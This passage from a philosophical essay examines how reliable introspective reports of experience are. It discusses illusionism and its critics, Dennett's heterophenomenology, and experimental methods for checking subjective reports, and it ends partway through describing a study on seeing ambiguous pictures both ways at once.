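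Suppose a viewer sees a hen with 48 speckles and guesses that it looked as if it had 40. If her experience included exactly 48, she was aware of them all and miscounted, which is a misclassification. But her experience may have had no definite number in it, just as a page at the edge of vision can look covered in text without any readable words. In that case, even the hen's true count of 48 would misdescribe her experience, and "lots of speckles" would be the accurate report. People usually say "lots", so the hen is a better example of the limits of introspection than of its errors.

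### The man who named colours wrongly

Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo's patient sorted colours without error but misnamed them. Unlike the person looking at the hen, he didn't recognise his limits. According to the description jacktlab quotes, he could also match colours to pictures of objects and give the usual colour of an object when he heard its name. He failed only at tasks that required him to connect a colour he saw with a spoken name.

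His accurate sorting suggests that he could classify the colours he saw, as long as he didn't have to use words. So the description that helps with the dental patient doesn't quite fit him. He may have been aware of a red patch, grouped it correctly with other red things, and then called it "green". His mistake would then be in naming the colour, which happens after classifying it.

It is less clear what he *believed* about his experience. Perhaps he heard himself say "green" and accepted that the patch looked green to him. That belief would be false, but he would have got it from his own speech and not from introspection. Or perhaps his sorting expressed what he really believed, and his words no longer did. Either way, he confidently gave wrong answers and didn't notice they were wrong.

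Researchers would have been badly misled if they had relied only on what he said. They discovered the problem because they also gave him matching and sorting tasks, which let him show what he saw in another way.

### A judgement without the experience

In all the cases so far, the person is having some experience. Schwitzgebel imagines neurosurgeons who remove the experience and leave only the judgement "I am having a reddish experience". If that is possible, such judgements are fallible.

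The surgeons' case affects the three arguments for immunity differently. The surgeons can't make the patient falsely think "I am thinking", because having that thought makes it true. Kripke's point about pain also still holds, but it doesn't protect the patient from error, since she has only a judgement and no feeling. Searle's argument would still guarantee that she is conscious if anything consciously seems to her to be the case, but not that she is having a reddish experience.

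Defenders of acquaintance can reply that an infallible judgement contains the experience, so the surgeons haven't produced an infallible judgement that is false. Without the experience, the patient has some other judgement, or an empty one, like a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them. Schwitzgebel notes that his argument requires only that a judgement of this sort could occur without the experience, not that the two are entirely separate.

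The reply resembles the view of many naive realists that seeing an apple is a different kind of state from hallucinating one, even if a person can't tell them apart. Likewise, a genuine introspective judgement may guarantee that the experience exists. But the surgeons' patient would say the same words with the same confidence, and she might be unable to tell that her judgement wasn't genuine. Genuine judgements would still be immune to error, but she couldn't use that immunity to check her report.

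The story about the surgeons counts against the infallibility of introspective reports but has little bearing on their reliability, because similar stories can cast doubt on whether a tomato exists as well as on the report that it looks red.

### Experiences that introspection never reaches

The surgeons' patient has a judgement without an experience. Shiller argues that people may also have "hidden qualia", which are experiences they cannot form any beliefs about by introspecting. Hidden qualia would be as vivid as any other experiences and would contribute to what it is like to be the person who has them.

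Shiller's argument assumes that experiences really have phenomenal character and that this character doesn't depend on what people believe about it. He notes that some experiences are hard to notice. Someone absorbed in a lecture, for example, may hear the hum of the air conditioning without thinking about it. Shiller thinks that if experiences can be harder and harder to notice, it would be arbitrary to deny that they can be impossible to notice. This step is doubtful, because the end of a scale can differ from everything before it. A loan can be as small as anyone likes, but a loan of nothing isn't a loan. He makes a stronger case by appealing to animals, many of which probably have experiences but can't form beliefs about them.

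Shiller argues that people actually have hidden experiences by considering how introspection might have evolved. People can't see ultraviolet light, presumably because their ancestors didn't need to. Forming beliefs about one's own brain also takes special machinery, and it would be surprising if evolution had supplied enough of it to cover every experience, including useless ones.

He suggests several places to look. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and uses sensory information to guide movement, but it has few connections to the areas that probably handle introspection. The two halves of the cortex process much of the same information, so they might produce duplicate experiences. Random firing of neurons might cause a kind of static. People might also have experiences in deep sleep that leave no memory, and constant experiences that they never notice because they never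 change.

Shiller argues that several small chances add up, though he doesn't claim that any of these is likely on its own. If each of the five had an independent 10% chance of being real, the chance that at least one was real would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But they don't look independent, because most assume that brain activity can produce experience without any link to the systems people use for thought and report. If that assumption is false, the ones that depend on it probably all fail. It is also unclear why an experience in the cerebellum would belong to the person and not to a separate subject within her head. Giustina and Kriegel would reject hidden experiences altogether, since on their theory every experience includes some awareness of itself.

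Hidden experiences could falsify only reports that an experience is absent. A person who says that her knee hurts could be right whatever was happening in her cerebellum. Chalmers's infallible judgements concern only experiences that a person has, and he accepts that she can wrongly believe she is *not* having a certain experience. So none of the three arguments rules out error by the blindsight patient who says he experiences nothing on his blind side, or by the viewer who says she had no visual experience of a gorilla.

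## Could phenomenal experience itself be an introspective illusion?

Shiller thinks people have experiences that they never detect through introspection. Illusionists claim almost the opposite, that introspection leads people to believe in a feature of experience that isn't there. They agree that people misjudge details, such as how sharp the edge of vision looks, but they draw the much stronger conclusion that people are also wrong to think that seeing a colour or having a headache has any phenomenal character at all.

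In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) describes illusionism as the view that people do see colours and have headaches, but that these states lack the phenomenal properties philosophers have traditionally thought made them conscious. This is narrower than the claim that nobody is conscious, which is how critics often interpret it. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, separates this strong illusionism from a weak kind, on which experiences do have phenomenal character and introspection only makes it wrongly seem non-physical. Armstrong's headless woman fits the weak kind. Only the strong kind, which "illusionism" refers to here, conflicts with phenomenal realism.

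The main reason for holding the view comes from how the brain works, and has little to do with experiments on introspection. When someone sees a banana, her eyes turn light into nerve signals. If seeing yellow also involves an inner yellow quality, Frankish argues, her brain must somehow turn the signals into that quality, and then turn the quality back into signals so that she can say "yellow". These extra steps seem pointless, like recording a video signal by filming the screen instead of connecting the recorder to the source.

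This is a good argument against qualities separate from brain activity. It is weaker against realists who think that phenomenal character is a kind of brain activity, since they don't need any conversion. But they still have to explain how brain activity could have such a character, and no explanation has won general acceptance. Illusionists only have to explain why people believe that brain activity has this character.

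### Experience as a pattern of reactions

Frankish follows Dennett in comparing consciousness to fame. Most stimuli that reach the senses have little effect on the brain. A few attract attention and set off reactions in many systems at once, including memory, emotion, decision making and speech, and even heartbeat and digestion. Information about these stimuli has become famous in the brain. Frankish claims that an experience is the sum of such reactions, and that they don't produce anything further. On his view, to see yellow is to undergo the reactions that yellow things typically cause when information about them becomes famous.

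In an illusion, something other than the usual stimulus triggers the pattern of responses. If a person stares at a purplish-blue patch for a minute and then looks at a white wall, the wall looks yellow because her retina has adapted to the patch. Even if she knows the wall is white, her visual system still responds as it would to a yellow surface, and she is reporting those responses when she says the wall seems yellow. Similarly, a viewer who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure and found them equal still responds to one as she would to a longer line, and she is reporting that response when she says it looks longer.

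Frankish also has to explain why experience seems to involve a simple inner quality when it is really a complicated set of reactions. He suggests that the brain monitors its own reactions because this helps people learn from one another. If one person has tasted a new fruit and can say that it is bitter, others needn't try it. For this the brain needs only an outline of each pattern of reactions, enough to recognise it and to tell that the reaction to yellow is closer to the reaction to orange than to the reaction to blue. So when a person attends to her experience, she finds something powerful and distinctive that she can't divide into parts or put into words, and she takes it for a quality inside her. Graziano's attention schema theory gives a similar explanation, in which the brain monitors its attention rather than its reactions.

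An outline would explain why people find it hard to describe what yellow is like. It might not explain why yellow seems *simple*, since failing to notice parts isn't the same as noticing that there are none. Armstrong's explanation had the same gap. Frankish's explanation requires the brain to represent its reactions as a single simple quality, and so far he has only a general reason to expect this.

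Frankish also uses his account to explain why people accept one another's reports of how things seem. One reason is that these reports describe how things affect a person, and she is usually better placed than anyone else to say. He adds that one of the reactions that make up seeing yellow is a readiness to think and say that something is yellow, or at least looks yellow. Someone who sincerely says so is therefore displaying part of that pattern of reactions as well as reporting it. He compares her to a fire alarm that plays a recording of a voice shouting, "The fire alarm is going off!" The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is how the alarm goes off.

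The comparison suits alarms better than people, because an alarm's going off consists entirely of its shout, whereas a person's readiness to say "yellow" is one reaction among many. Geschwind and Fusillo's patient sorted colours correctly but misnamed them, so the patient's words fit one pattern of reactions and the sorting fit another. Frankish accepts that people can be wrong about their experience and that the brain's self-monitoring may malfunction, but his account does support the general accuracy of everyday reports. If he is right, a viewer who says that one line looks longer is describing a real fact about herself, and she is mistaken only if she adds that the look has a special inner quality.

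### Red stripes that are nowhere

Dennett's favourite example is an afterimage. Someone stares at a picture of the American flag in the wrong colours, with green stripes, then looks at a white surface and seems to see a flag with red stripes. Tye (2018) explains in *The Grand Illusion*, a review of one of Dennett's books, that there are no red stripes on the surface, on her retina or in her brain. Dennett holds that no red stripe exists anywhere, although her brain represents red stripes and she judges that she seems to see them. He therefore rejects the inference that the stripes must be in her mind because something seems red and striped to her.

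A representation needn't have the properties it represents. Tye's example is the American eagle, which represents a large country without being large. Similarly, a brain state can represent a red stripe without being red or striped.

Tye accepts all of this but thinks Dennett should have stopped there. He holds that seeming to see a red stripe is a real mental state, a representation that becomes a conscious experience through its role in the brain. The afterimage is therefore a good argument against red objects in the mind, but few realists today believe in such objects. When they say that someone has a reddish experience, they don't mean that the experience is red in the way a tomato is.

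To conclude from the missing stripe that phenomenal character is missing, Dennett must also claim that seeming to see a stripe consists entirely in representing and judging. He makes this claim in a 2007 paper, writing that if materialism is true "there are no real seemings", and that judgements are about qualia in the way that novels are about their characters. The afterimage is equally consistent with this claim and with Tye's.

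### Whether the illusion would itself be an experience

Many philosophers think that illusionism refutes itself. Maung (2023), in *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*, quotes William Seager's short version of the objection, which Seager calls "the obvious argument". It runs roughly as follows.

1. If consciousness is an illusion, it merely seems to exist.
2. Whenever something seems to exist, that seeming is a conscious state.
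3. So consciousness exists.

Searle makes the same point when he says that the appearance of consciousness is its reality. In a 2018 exchange with Dennett, Galen Strawson argued that any illusion of having experience is itself an experience. The woman looking at the afterimage can hardly doubt that it looked to her as if there were red stripes, even if she doubts that there are any.

Illusionists reject premise 2. "It seems" can express an opinion without describing any experience, as in Schwitzgebel's remark about the Democrats. Frankish's account of the illusion includes reactions as well as opinions. He asks realists to think of all the effects that direct awareness of inner qualities would have on a person, including a firm belief that she has such awareness, and then to imagine those effects without the qualities. He says the illusion consists in having those effects and involves no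 further experience.

This reply shows that illusionism doesn't contradict itself, but Beghetto explains why it doesn't settle much else. She calls the realists' principle "No-Gap", the thesis that the appearance and the reality of phenomenal properties are indistinguishable. If it is true, nobody can be under an illusion of having them. But "appearance" has two meanings. Red appears to someone in the phenomenal sense when there is something it is like for her to see it, and in the epistemic sense when she is disposed to judge that something red is appearing.

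An illusionist can accept No-Gap in the phenomenal sense, because she thinks nothing ever appears to anyone phenomenally. She thinks it is false in the epistemic sense, because people's dispositions to judge can mislead them. A realist who uses No-Gap to refute illusionism therefore assumes that people have phenomenal appearances, which the illusionist denies, but an illusionist who dismisses No-Gap also assumes her own theory.

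Illusionists appeal to simplicity to break the tie. They say that if their view is possible, it should be the default, because it explains people's beliefs about experience without any mysterious properties. That seems too quick, because simplicity favours one theory over another when both explain the same facts, and realists think illusionism omits the most obvious fact, that we have phenomenal experience.

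Realists might appeal to acquaintance to break the tie. Giustina holds that people have a primitive kind of introspection, prior to judgement, that gives them infallible knowledge of phenomenal character. Beghetto argues that this fails because, however Giustina understands infallibility, it either leaves illusionism a coherent possibility or undermines the claim that primitive introspection gives infallible knowledge. The problem is similar to the earlier one with awareness without classification, since a person needs a judgement to rule anything out.

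In his reply to Strawson, Dennett insists that consciousness exists but isn't what most people think it is. He finds it strange to suppose that anyone could learn the essential nature of something simply by undergoing it. Some people with cancer think they know something fundamental about it because it is theirs, but what they know is how it seems to them. Strawson answers that consciousness in Dennett's sense includes only information processing and behaviour, which a "zombie" could share. (Philosophers use this word for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience.)

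Dennett's comparison of pain with cancer is good up to a point. A tumour's nature has nothing to do with how it feels, so nobody would expect a patient to discover that nature by feeling ill. Realists think pain is different, because how it feels is at least part of what it is. Even so, a person might know that her pain hurts without knowing what hurting consists in, so the comparison supports weak illusionism better than Dennett's own view.

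### What judgements and reactions might leave out

If seeming is only judging, some experiences look hard to explain. Maung points out that a newborn baby is presumably conscious but can't yet judge that it is, so it has no false judgement for an illusionist to explain away. Maung also borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which a white box stands under a bulb whose light slowly turns red. An observer may judge throughout that the box is white, although it looks redder and redder to her.

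These cases count against a theory that includes only judgements, but Frankish's also includes reactions. A baby has much of the pattern that he identifies with pain if it cries, tenses and later avoids whatever hurt it. It hasn't formed any false beliefs about the pattern. The observer's visual system also responds differently as the light changes, even if her opinion about the box stays the same.

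Jesse Prinz objects that experience is much more detailed than belief. Someone looking at a hillside in autumn sees countless shades without forming a belief about each one. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to several critics, Frankish (2016) suggests that the detail comes from the brain's sensory representations, and that introspection adds only the idea of a phenomenal quality with *this* content. He admits that this is "hand-waving", but thinks it points towards a workable research programme.

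In his most challenging example, Siewert compares blindsight with very blurred sight. Someone with extremely poor eyesight might be able to judge no more about an object than a blindsight patient can. Yet seeing the blur is an experience, and blindsight, as most researchers describe it, is not. An illusionist can point to other differences. The patient usually has to be asked before he says anything about the object, whereas the person with blurred sight mentions it unprompted, remembers it and may walk towards it. If the patient also did all of this and insisted that he could see, anyone, including him, would find it hard to say what he still lacked.

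Pain is the hardest case for the illusionist. Maung reports Chalmers's argument that people sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism is true nobody does, so illusionism is false. Chalmers concedes that an illusionist could accuse him of assuming what he has to prove. Frankish would say that people really are in pain, because they undergo the reactions that make it up, including distress and a strong wish for it to stop. But a person with toothache would usually say that she wants it to stop *because* it hurts. In Frankish's account, the hurting isn't something separate that could explain her distress, because the distress is part of the hurting.

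An illusionist will answer that the brain's simplified model of its own reactions would produce this conviction that there is a hurt behind the distress. That is possible, but nobody has yet described the mechanism in enough detail to test it. Until someone does, realists can reasonably say that illusionists haven't given the explanation they promised of why pain seems to hurt.

### Why this illusion is so hard to imagine

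In *Can you believe it?*, the philosopher Kammerer is sympathetic to illusionism but thinks other illusionists have neglected a difficulty he calls the illusion meta-problem. People who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines easily accept that the lines are equal but look unequal, whereas hardly anyone can make sense of seeming to be in pain without being in pain.

People's firmer belief in their pains is only part of the difference. Kammerer is extremely sure that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he has none and is dreaming or hallucinating them. When he tries to imagine that he only seems to be having a visual experience of a friend's red dress, he can't separate the seeming from the experience. He argues that a good illusionist theory should explain why its central claim sounds close to nonsense.

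jacktlab, in *Why I am not (yet) an illusionist*, describes the same obstacle. One article persuaded jacktlab within days to stop believing in a deep, lasting personal identity, and a single book did the same for free will. Several books and papers on illusionism had no such effect. But the resistance wasn't permanent. In an update in June 2026, jacktlab reported being about 60% confident in illusionism for the past few months, and kept from 80% or 90% by this very difficulty.

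Pete Mandik doubts that there is much of an illusion to explain. In *Meta-Illusionism & Qualia Quietism* (2016), he complains that philosophers define "phenomenal" using a small circle of other technical terms, so he has little idea what it would be for anything to *seem* phenomenal. Frankish replies that some illusions affect only people with the right background. The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, misleads only people with some grasp of probability. The reply is fair, but it makes the illusion less like the Müller-Lyer figure, which misleads people who have never thought about geometry.

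#### Two explanations that Kammerer rejects

Graziano compares resistance to his theory with resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours. Human vision represents white as pure, so people were reluctant to believe Newton. Kammerer answers that people could still understand Newton's claim. A strong tendency to believe something explains why people reject the alternative, but not why they struggle to form any clear idea of it.

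The philosopher Derk Pereboom has explored the hypothesis that introspection represents experiences as having a qualitative nature that they lack. He suggests that such mistakes aren't hard to imagine. In his example, a blindfolded student who expects a razor to cut his throat feels an icicle instead and briefly mistakes the cold for pain.

This is easy to understand as a mistaken *judgement*. Kammerer thinks illusionists need a false *appearance* instead, and he explains the difference with a white table. Someone who expects a yellow table may call it yellow without looking properly, even though it looks white to her. Under yellow light, it would look yellow however carefully she looked. For the student to have had an illusion of pain, everything must have appeared to him just as if he were in pain, even if he had attended carefully. Kammerer says that people who imagine the story that way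 are inclined to conclude that the student really was in pain for a moment.

Pereboom also suggests that people find illusionism hard to accept because they have so few independent checks on introspection. Kammerer imagines physicists who can detect a new particle only with a device that takes roughly all the gold on Earth to build. They could never build a second device to check the first, but they could easily imagine that it was faulty. When Joseph Levine objected that people already know how detectors can go wrong, Kammerer imagined one left behind by aliens. Nobody knows how it works or quite what it detects, yet anyone can suppose that it is broken.

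These thought experiments are persuasive. A lack of checks may help a mistake persist, as it seems to with peripheral vision, but it doesn't make the mistake inconceivable. People don't generally find it absurd that the edge of vision might be less sharp than it seems.

#### A theory of minds that rules the illusion out

Kammerer's own explanation, in *The illusion of conscious experience*, is that people understand minds through an inborn theory, which they apply automatically and can't easily inspect. According to this theory, something appears to a person because she is in an inner state that resembles it. When she sees a red rose, she is in whichever of her possible states most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could be in that state when there is no rose, so people find it easy to imagine hallucinating one.

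The theory gives a strange result when the thing that appears is itself an experience.

1. Something appears to a person only if she is in the inner state that most resembles it.
2. The inner state that most resembles an experience of a red rose is an experience of a red rose.
3. So an experience of a red rose appears to her only if she is having one.

Premise 2 is trivial, because nothing resembles a thing more than the thing itself. So anyone who thinks about minds this way will find it contradictory for an experience to appear to someone who isn't having it. The theory also implies the converse, that a person who has an experience is already in the state that makes it appear to her. This would explain why people find it natural to think that nobody could have an experience without being aware of it.

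Kammerer believes that premise 1 is false and that the inborn theory is mistaken, as people's untaught ideas about physics often are. The contradiction disappears if an appearance is instead a brief disposition to believe something that further knowledge doesn't remove. On that definition, it could appear to someone that she is in pain when she has no phenomenal pain.

The explanation is ingenious, but Kammerer offers no direct evidence that people have such a theory, and he says he aims only to show how the difficulty could arise. Acquaintance offers a more direct explanation, that people can't conceive of seeming to be in pain without pain because it can't happen. Kammerer grants that this is a natural explanation, but adds that realists who reject acquaintance, as Armstrong did, face the same puzzle as illusionists. Even if people do have the inborn theory, they might have it whether or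 not phenomenal character exists. At most, Kammerer has shown that the strangeness of illusionism is weak evidence against it.

### From wrong details to nothing there

Frankish begins his case against the traditional view with people's mistakes about peripheral vision and unnoticed changes. As before, a realist can reply that people must have an experience in order to misdescribe it. A mistake about the details of an experience doesn't show that there was no experience, just as a witness's mistake about a number plate doesn't show that there was no car.

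Some critics of introspection stop well short of illusionism. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who calls her view "delusionism", thinks people are wrong to believe in a continuous stream of consciousness, but she seems to accept that they have moments of experience when they introspect. Frankish doubts that this view is stable, because if some physical property makes those moments conscious, scientists could in principle find out whether the brain also has it at other times. Blackmore denies that they could. But she could give up that denial and still accept the moments of experience, so Frankish's objection is hardly a reason to become an illusionist.

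Mistakes about details may even help the realist. The philosopher Amber Ross argues that real properties don't depend on what people believe about them, so if a person's beliefs helped determine what her experience was like, its phenomenal character would be a kind of fiction. This argument threatens realists who make introspection infallible by tying experience closely to judgement, but not those who accept that people can be wrong about their experience.

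Illusionists can reply that the comparison with a witness is misleading. The police can check a witness's report of a car against tyre marks and other people's reports, but the only evidence for phenomenal character comes from introspection, which has been wrong before. Illusionists also don't need to assume that phenomenal character exists to describe the behaviour of people who believe in it.

An example that Frankish takes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey shows how a mistake about existence might work. One can build a solid object that, from one angle, looks like a Penrose triangle, a figure whose corners couldn't fit together in space. A viewer who calls it an impossible triangle has picked out a real object, and she may reliably recognise others like it, but nothing has the shape she describes. Similarly, people might reliably recognise pains and experiences of yellow while describing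 them as having qualities that nothing has. This meets the realist's point, since there is something to misdescribe, but that thing needn't have any phenomenal character.

The triangle analogy doesn't show that experience is an illusion. With the triangle, people can walk around the object and see how the trick works. Illusionists have no comparable second view of a pain, so they rely on the theoretical argument that phenomenal character would fit badly into the physical world. Experiments with playing cards and gorillas add little to that argument, though they help show that introspection is fallible, which illusionism requires.

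The two sides may also be closer than they sound. Schwitzgebel defines phenomenal consciousness by example, as the most obvious feature that a list of clear cases share and other states lack. Frankish accepts that there is such a feature, but thinks it may be the tendency to make people believe in phenomenal properties. Manzotti and Perconti (2026), in *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, take a middle position. They argue against qualia understood as private, intrinsic and directly revealed properties, but insist that experiences occur and differ in quality. In their view, a person usually has special authority to describe her own pain, though she can misclassify it. If illusionists deny only qualia in this strong sense, many realists could agree with them. They would still disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be in pain beyond reacting and judging.

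#### Whether people would be entitled to believe in it

Maung argues that illusionists have at most challenged people's justification for believing in phenomenal character. Suppose a thirsty traveller in a desert believes, purely from wishful thinking, that there is water ahead. His belief may still be true. Likewise, even if brain processes fully explain why people believe that they have experiences, it doesn't follow that they have none.

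That is correct, but losing the justification would still be serious. If the traveller learned that thirst alone had produced his belief, he would no longer have a reason to expect water. Maung therefore argues that acquaintance provides a justification that doesn't depend on causes. On this view, having a red experience justifies the belief that one is having it, even if the experience didn't help cause the belief. An illusionist will answer that people would feel just as acquainted with their experience if it had no phenomenal character, so they can't tell from that feeling whether it has any.

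To meet the illusionist's argument in its strongest form, Maung grants that experience has no causal role, but many realists would not. If phenomenal character is some physical activity in the brain, it may help to cause a person's judgement that she is in pain. A complete account of the brain processes behind that judgement would then include her experience, even if the word "experience" never appeared in it. So the argument from causes is strong against qualities that have no effects, but much weaker against realism that identifies phenomenal character with something physical.

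Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism. He argues that illusionists who are also physicalists undermine the evidence for their own picture of the world, since that picture is based on observation. Frankish replies that illusionism doesn't make experience wholly illusory. Someone can be right that she is seeing a red postbox and wrong that her experience has a reddish feel. Physics relies only on the first kind of judgement. The science of illusions also relies on people to say which of two equal lines looks longer, but on Frankish's account those reports are usually true as well, since they describe how people respond to the lines.

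## How introspective reports are checked and used

Realists and illusionists can use the same reports, although they disagree about what the reports describe. Until that disagreement is settled, researchers still have to decide how far to believe what people say about their experience.

### Recording beliefs without endorsing them

Dennett recommends that researchers neither believe nor disbelieve the reports at first. His method, heterophenomenology (the study of another person's experience), starts with what people say and which buttons they press. The researcher interprets these responses and lists what each person believes about her own experience. Dennett compares this to reading a novel, since a reader can work out what happens without asking whether the story is true. The researcher then uses evidence about the person's brain and surroundings to check whether the beliefs are true.

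Dennett admits that heterophenomenology can be a little creepy. If someone burst into the laboratory to warn of a fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would record her belief that the building is on fire, then ask what it is like for her to believe it.

He argues that psychologists already work this way, and cites an experiment that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971. People looked at pairs of line drawings and decided whether they showed the same object from different angles. Most said they did this by turning one of the objects in their imagination. If psychologists simply believed such reports, they would not have needed the experiment. Shepard and Metzler measured how long the answers took, and found that the time rose steadily with the angle between the drawings, as if people were turning an image at about 60 degrees per second. Other psychologists then proposed different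 explanations for the timing.

The philosopher Joseph Levine objects that a theory of consciousness must explain experiences themselves, not only people's judgments about them. Dennett replies that if people have experiences they don't believe they have, they can't report them, so Levine's approach yields no extra data. He adds that if people believe in experiences they don't have, a theory needs to explain the beliefs rather than the experiences.

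This is a good argument about what to put in the catalogue, but a theory's data can differ from what it explains. An astronomer's data are images from a telescope, but she wants to explain the stars. Chalmers (2004) makes a similar point about music in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?* A theory could explain the sound, its effects on the listener's ear and brain, and everything she says about it, but in his view it would still leave out what the music is like for her.

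Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, adds that Dennett isn't neutral, because he has already decided that qualia don't exist. Dennett's theory does deny qualia, but researchers can use his method without accepting that. A realist about qualia could compile the same catalogue of people's beliefs about their experience and later conclude that most of them are correct.

Velmans prefers "critical phenomenology", in which researchers assume that people really have experiences but treat their descriptions with caution. Dennett challenged his critics to name an experiment that this approach allows and his own, heterophenomenology, forbids. Chalmers conceded that the two approaches allow the same experiments and differ only in how they interpret the results. The difference matters most when a report is the only evidence. If a patient has a headache that no test can detect,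 a critical phenomenologist provisionally accepts that her head hurts, while a heterophenomenologist records that she believes it does.

Dennett does not accept a scientist's private introspection as evidence until she has tested her idea on other people. Belt (2020) replies in *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered* that the philosopher Edmund Husserl's method of describing experience already includes correction by others. But the vote at Santa Cruz suggests that consulting more people may not settle a dispute if they rely only on their own introspection.

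### Why the stimulus can't supply the right answer

In a typical detection experiment, a faint flash appears on a screen on some trials, and the researcher counts a "yes" on any other trial as a false alarm. But if the question was about the participant's experience, and she had an experience like that of a faint flash, her "yes" is correct even though no flash appeared. Lyyra (2019), in *Semantics for Subjective Measures of Perceptual Experience*, argues that when researchers ask about experience, the presence or absence of the stimulus shouldn't affect whether they count the answer as correct.

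A report that matches the stimulus can also misdescribe the experience. Someone who says they saw a flash on a trial that contained one may have experienced nothing and guessed.

Calculating sensitivity and criterion doesn't solve this problem, because both calculations compare people's answers with the stimulus. If someone starts saying yes more often, she may have become more willing to report faint experiences, or she may be having more of them.

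Some researchers use the Perceptual Awareness Scale to try to direct people's attention to their experience. It has four grades: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. Persuh objects that the ratings measure only how well people tell a stimulus from its background. Lyyra answers that what a rating measures depends on what the researchers asked people to rate. That seems right, as long as people answer the question they were asked. The scale doesn't make this easy, because its descriptions of the grades mention "the stimulus". Researchers have also judged the scale partly by how well its ratings predict correct answers, which is an odd test because experience can differ from the stimulus.

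Incentives can also affect ratings. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025) used unpleasant sounds and financial penalties to change the standards people applied when they rated how clearly they had perceived something. They concluded that such ratings don't reliably measure what researchers intend. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, reply that researchers have known about these limits for decades and still find the ratings useful. The problem still matters, but it is most serious when a study compares ratings that people gave under different incentives.

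### Repeating, matching and measuring the body

The stimulus can't show whether a report of experience is right, so researchers look for other evidence. The simplest check is to ask again. According to Kane and colleagues, people who often report mind-wandering during one laboratory task also tend to report it during others, although these rates only weakly or modestly predict their reports in daily life. Consistency is a fairly weak check, because someone with a fixed but false idea of herself would also give consistent reports.

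Matching tasks, such as adjusting one Müller-Lyer shaft until it looks as long as the other, avoid some of the problems with words and rating scales. *How to measure subjective experience*, an Amsterdam thesis, uses a version called controlled reproduction. People's decisions shifted when some stimuli became more common or some answers paid better, but their reproductions didn't. Visual illusions and changes in attention did alter the reproductions. This is good evidence that those illusions change how things look, not just how people choose to answer.

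Reproductions can also be biased, for example by what people saw on earlier trials. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* acknowledges this but points out that a bias could hide a real change in experience only by cancelling it almost exactly. A more basic limit is that matching shows only that two things look alike to a person. If one person's experience of red were like another's experience of green, both could still match the same two red patches.

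Behaviour can support reports that would otherwise be hard to believe. Some people with synaesthesia say that black letters or numbers give them experiences of colour. Chalmers cites a 2001 study by Ramachandran and Hubbard in which certain patterns stood out at once for people with synaesthesia but not for others, much as a group of red digits stands out among green ones. If the synaesthetes had merely learned to associate numbers with colours, the patterns probably wouldn't have stood out this way.

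Researchers can also check introspective reports against bodily measures. In the rubber-hand illusion, people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. Researchers ask them to rate statements about this feeling, and also measure the change in their skin conductance when something threatens the fake hand and how far the felt position of their real hand drifts. *The self, its body and its brain* describes studies in which ratings and bodily measures matched overall but sometimes diverged. When they diverge, the ratings may be wrong, or the two may be measuring different parts of the illusion.

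Kane and colleagues describe similar evidence about mind-wandering. People's reports that their thoughts have wandered vary with their pupil size and the electrical activity in their brains. They could hardly be adjusting their answers to fit these measures, since they don't know what the measures show. But asking can affect the answers. In two of three studies that varied how often researchers interrupted people to ask, more frequent interruptions led to fewer reports of mind-wandering.

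### When other evidence overrules a report

No single measure is enough to reject a report of experience, but several kinds of evidence together sometimes are. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, discusses Anton's syndrome, in which people who are blind insist that they can see. If a doctor holds out his left hand, they offer their right. They may say that he is wearing a tie when he isn't, or that there is a window in a room that has none. They have severe damage to the visual cortex, and they describe only what anyone would expect in a doctor's office. Pauen concludes that they are filling in from general knowledge and have no visual experience to report.

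If he is right, these patients are a real counterpart to the imaginary patient whose surgeons gave her a judgement without an experience. But they might be picturing the tie and mistaking their mental image for sight, in which case they have an experience and misclassify it. Pauen suggests that brain measures could help to test for hallucinations, and they might help to test for imagery too.

Other evidence can also support a surprising report. Badly wounded people sometimes say they feel no pain. Pauen points out that under high stress, mechanisms in the spinal cord can stop pain signals from reaching the brain, so these people are probably right, even though an observer might think they are being brave or in denial.

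The psychologist Morten Overgaard argues that physical measures can never take priority over reports, because researchers needed reports to validate the measures. For example, they can use a kind of brain activity as a sign of pain only because it has occurred in people who said they were in pain. Pauen replies that a measure validated by many trustworthy reports can still show that a particular report is wrong. The history of thermometers supports him. People first trusted thermometers because the readings rose when things felt warmer, but a thermometer can now show someone whose hands are cold that the water isn't as hot as it feels.

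A mistake that nearly everyone makes is harder to correct. Suppose people wrongly say that their whole visual field looks sharp. If researchers use those reports to identify the brain activity that goes with sharp-looking vision, the resulting brain measure will have the same error. Researchers would need to validate the measure another way to discover the error, perhaps with reports about what people are looking at directly.

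### People who see both pictures at once

Rubin's vase is a drawing that people can see either as a vase or as two faces in profile. Psychologists have generally assumed that nobody sees both together, because the edge between the vase and the faces can belong to only one of them at a time. But a patient whom the psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls Fran told him she saw both at once. When he happened to turn the drawing on its side, she exclaimed that now it was alternating and that she understood what he had been asking. She could evidently tell the difference between the two experiences, which makes it less likely she had misunderstood the question.

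*Seeing Double* (Filevich, Becker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether to believe people who report seeing both versions of an ambiguous picture at once. In an online survey of 282 people, mostly psychology students, 39% of men and 41% of women said they saw both versions at once or found it easier to see them that way. The researchers then recruited 17 people who had said this about more than half of the survey pictures, and scanned their brains while they looked at 14 new pictures, each of which could be seen as a face or a landscape. Participants held down one key while they saw the face, another while they saw the landscape, and both keys while they saw both.

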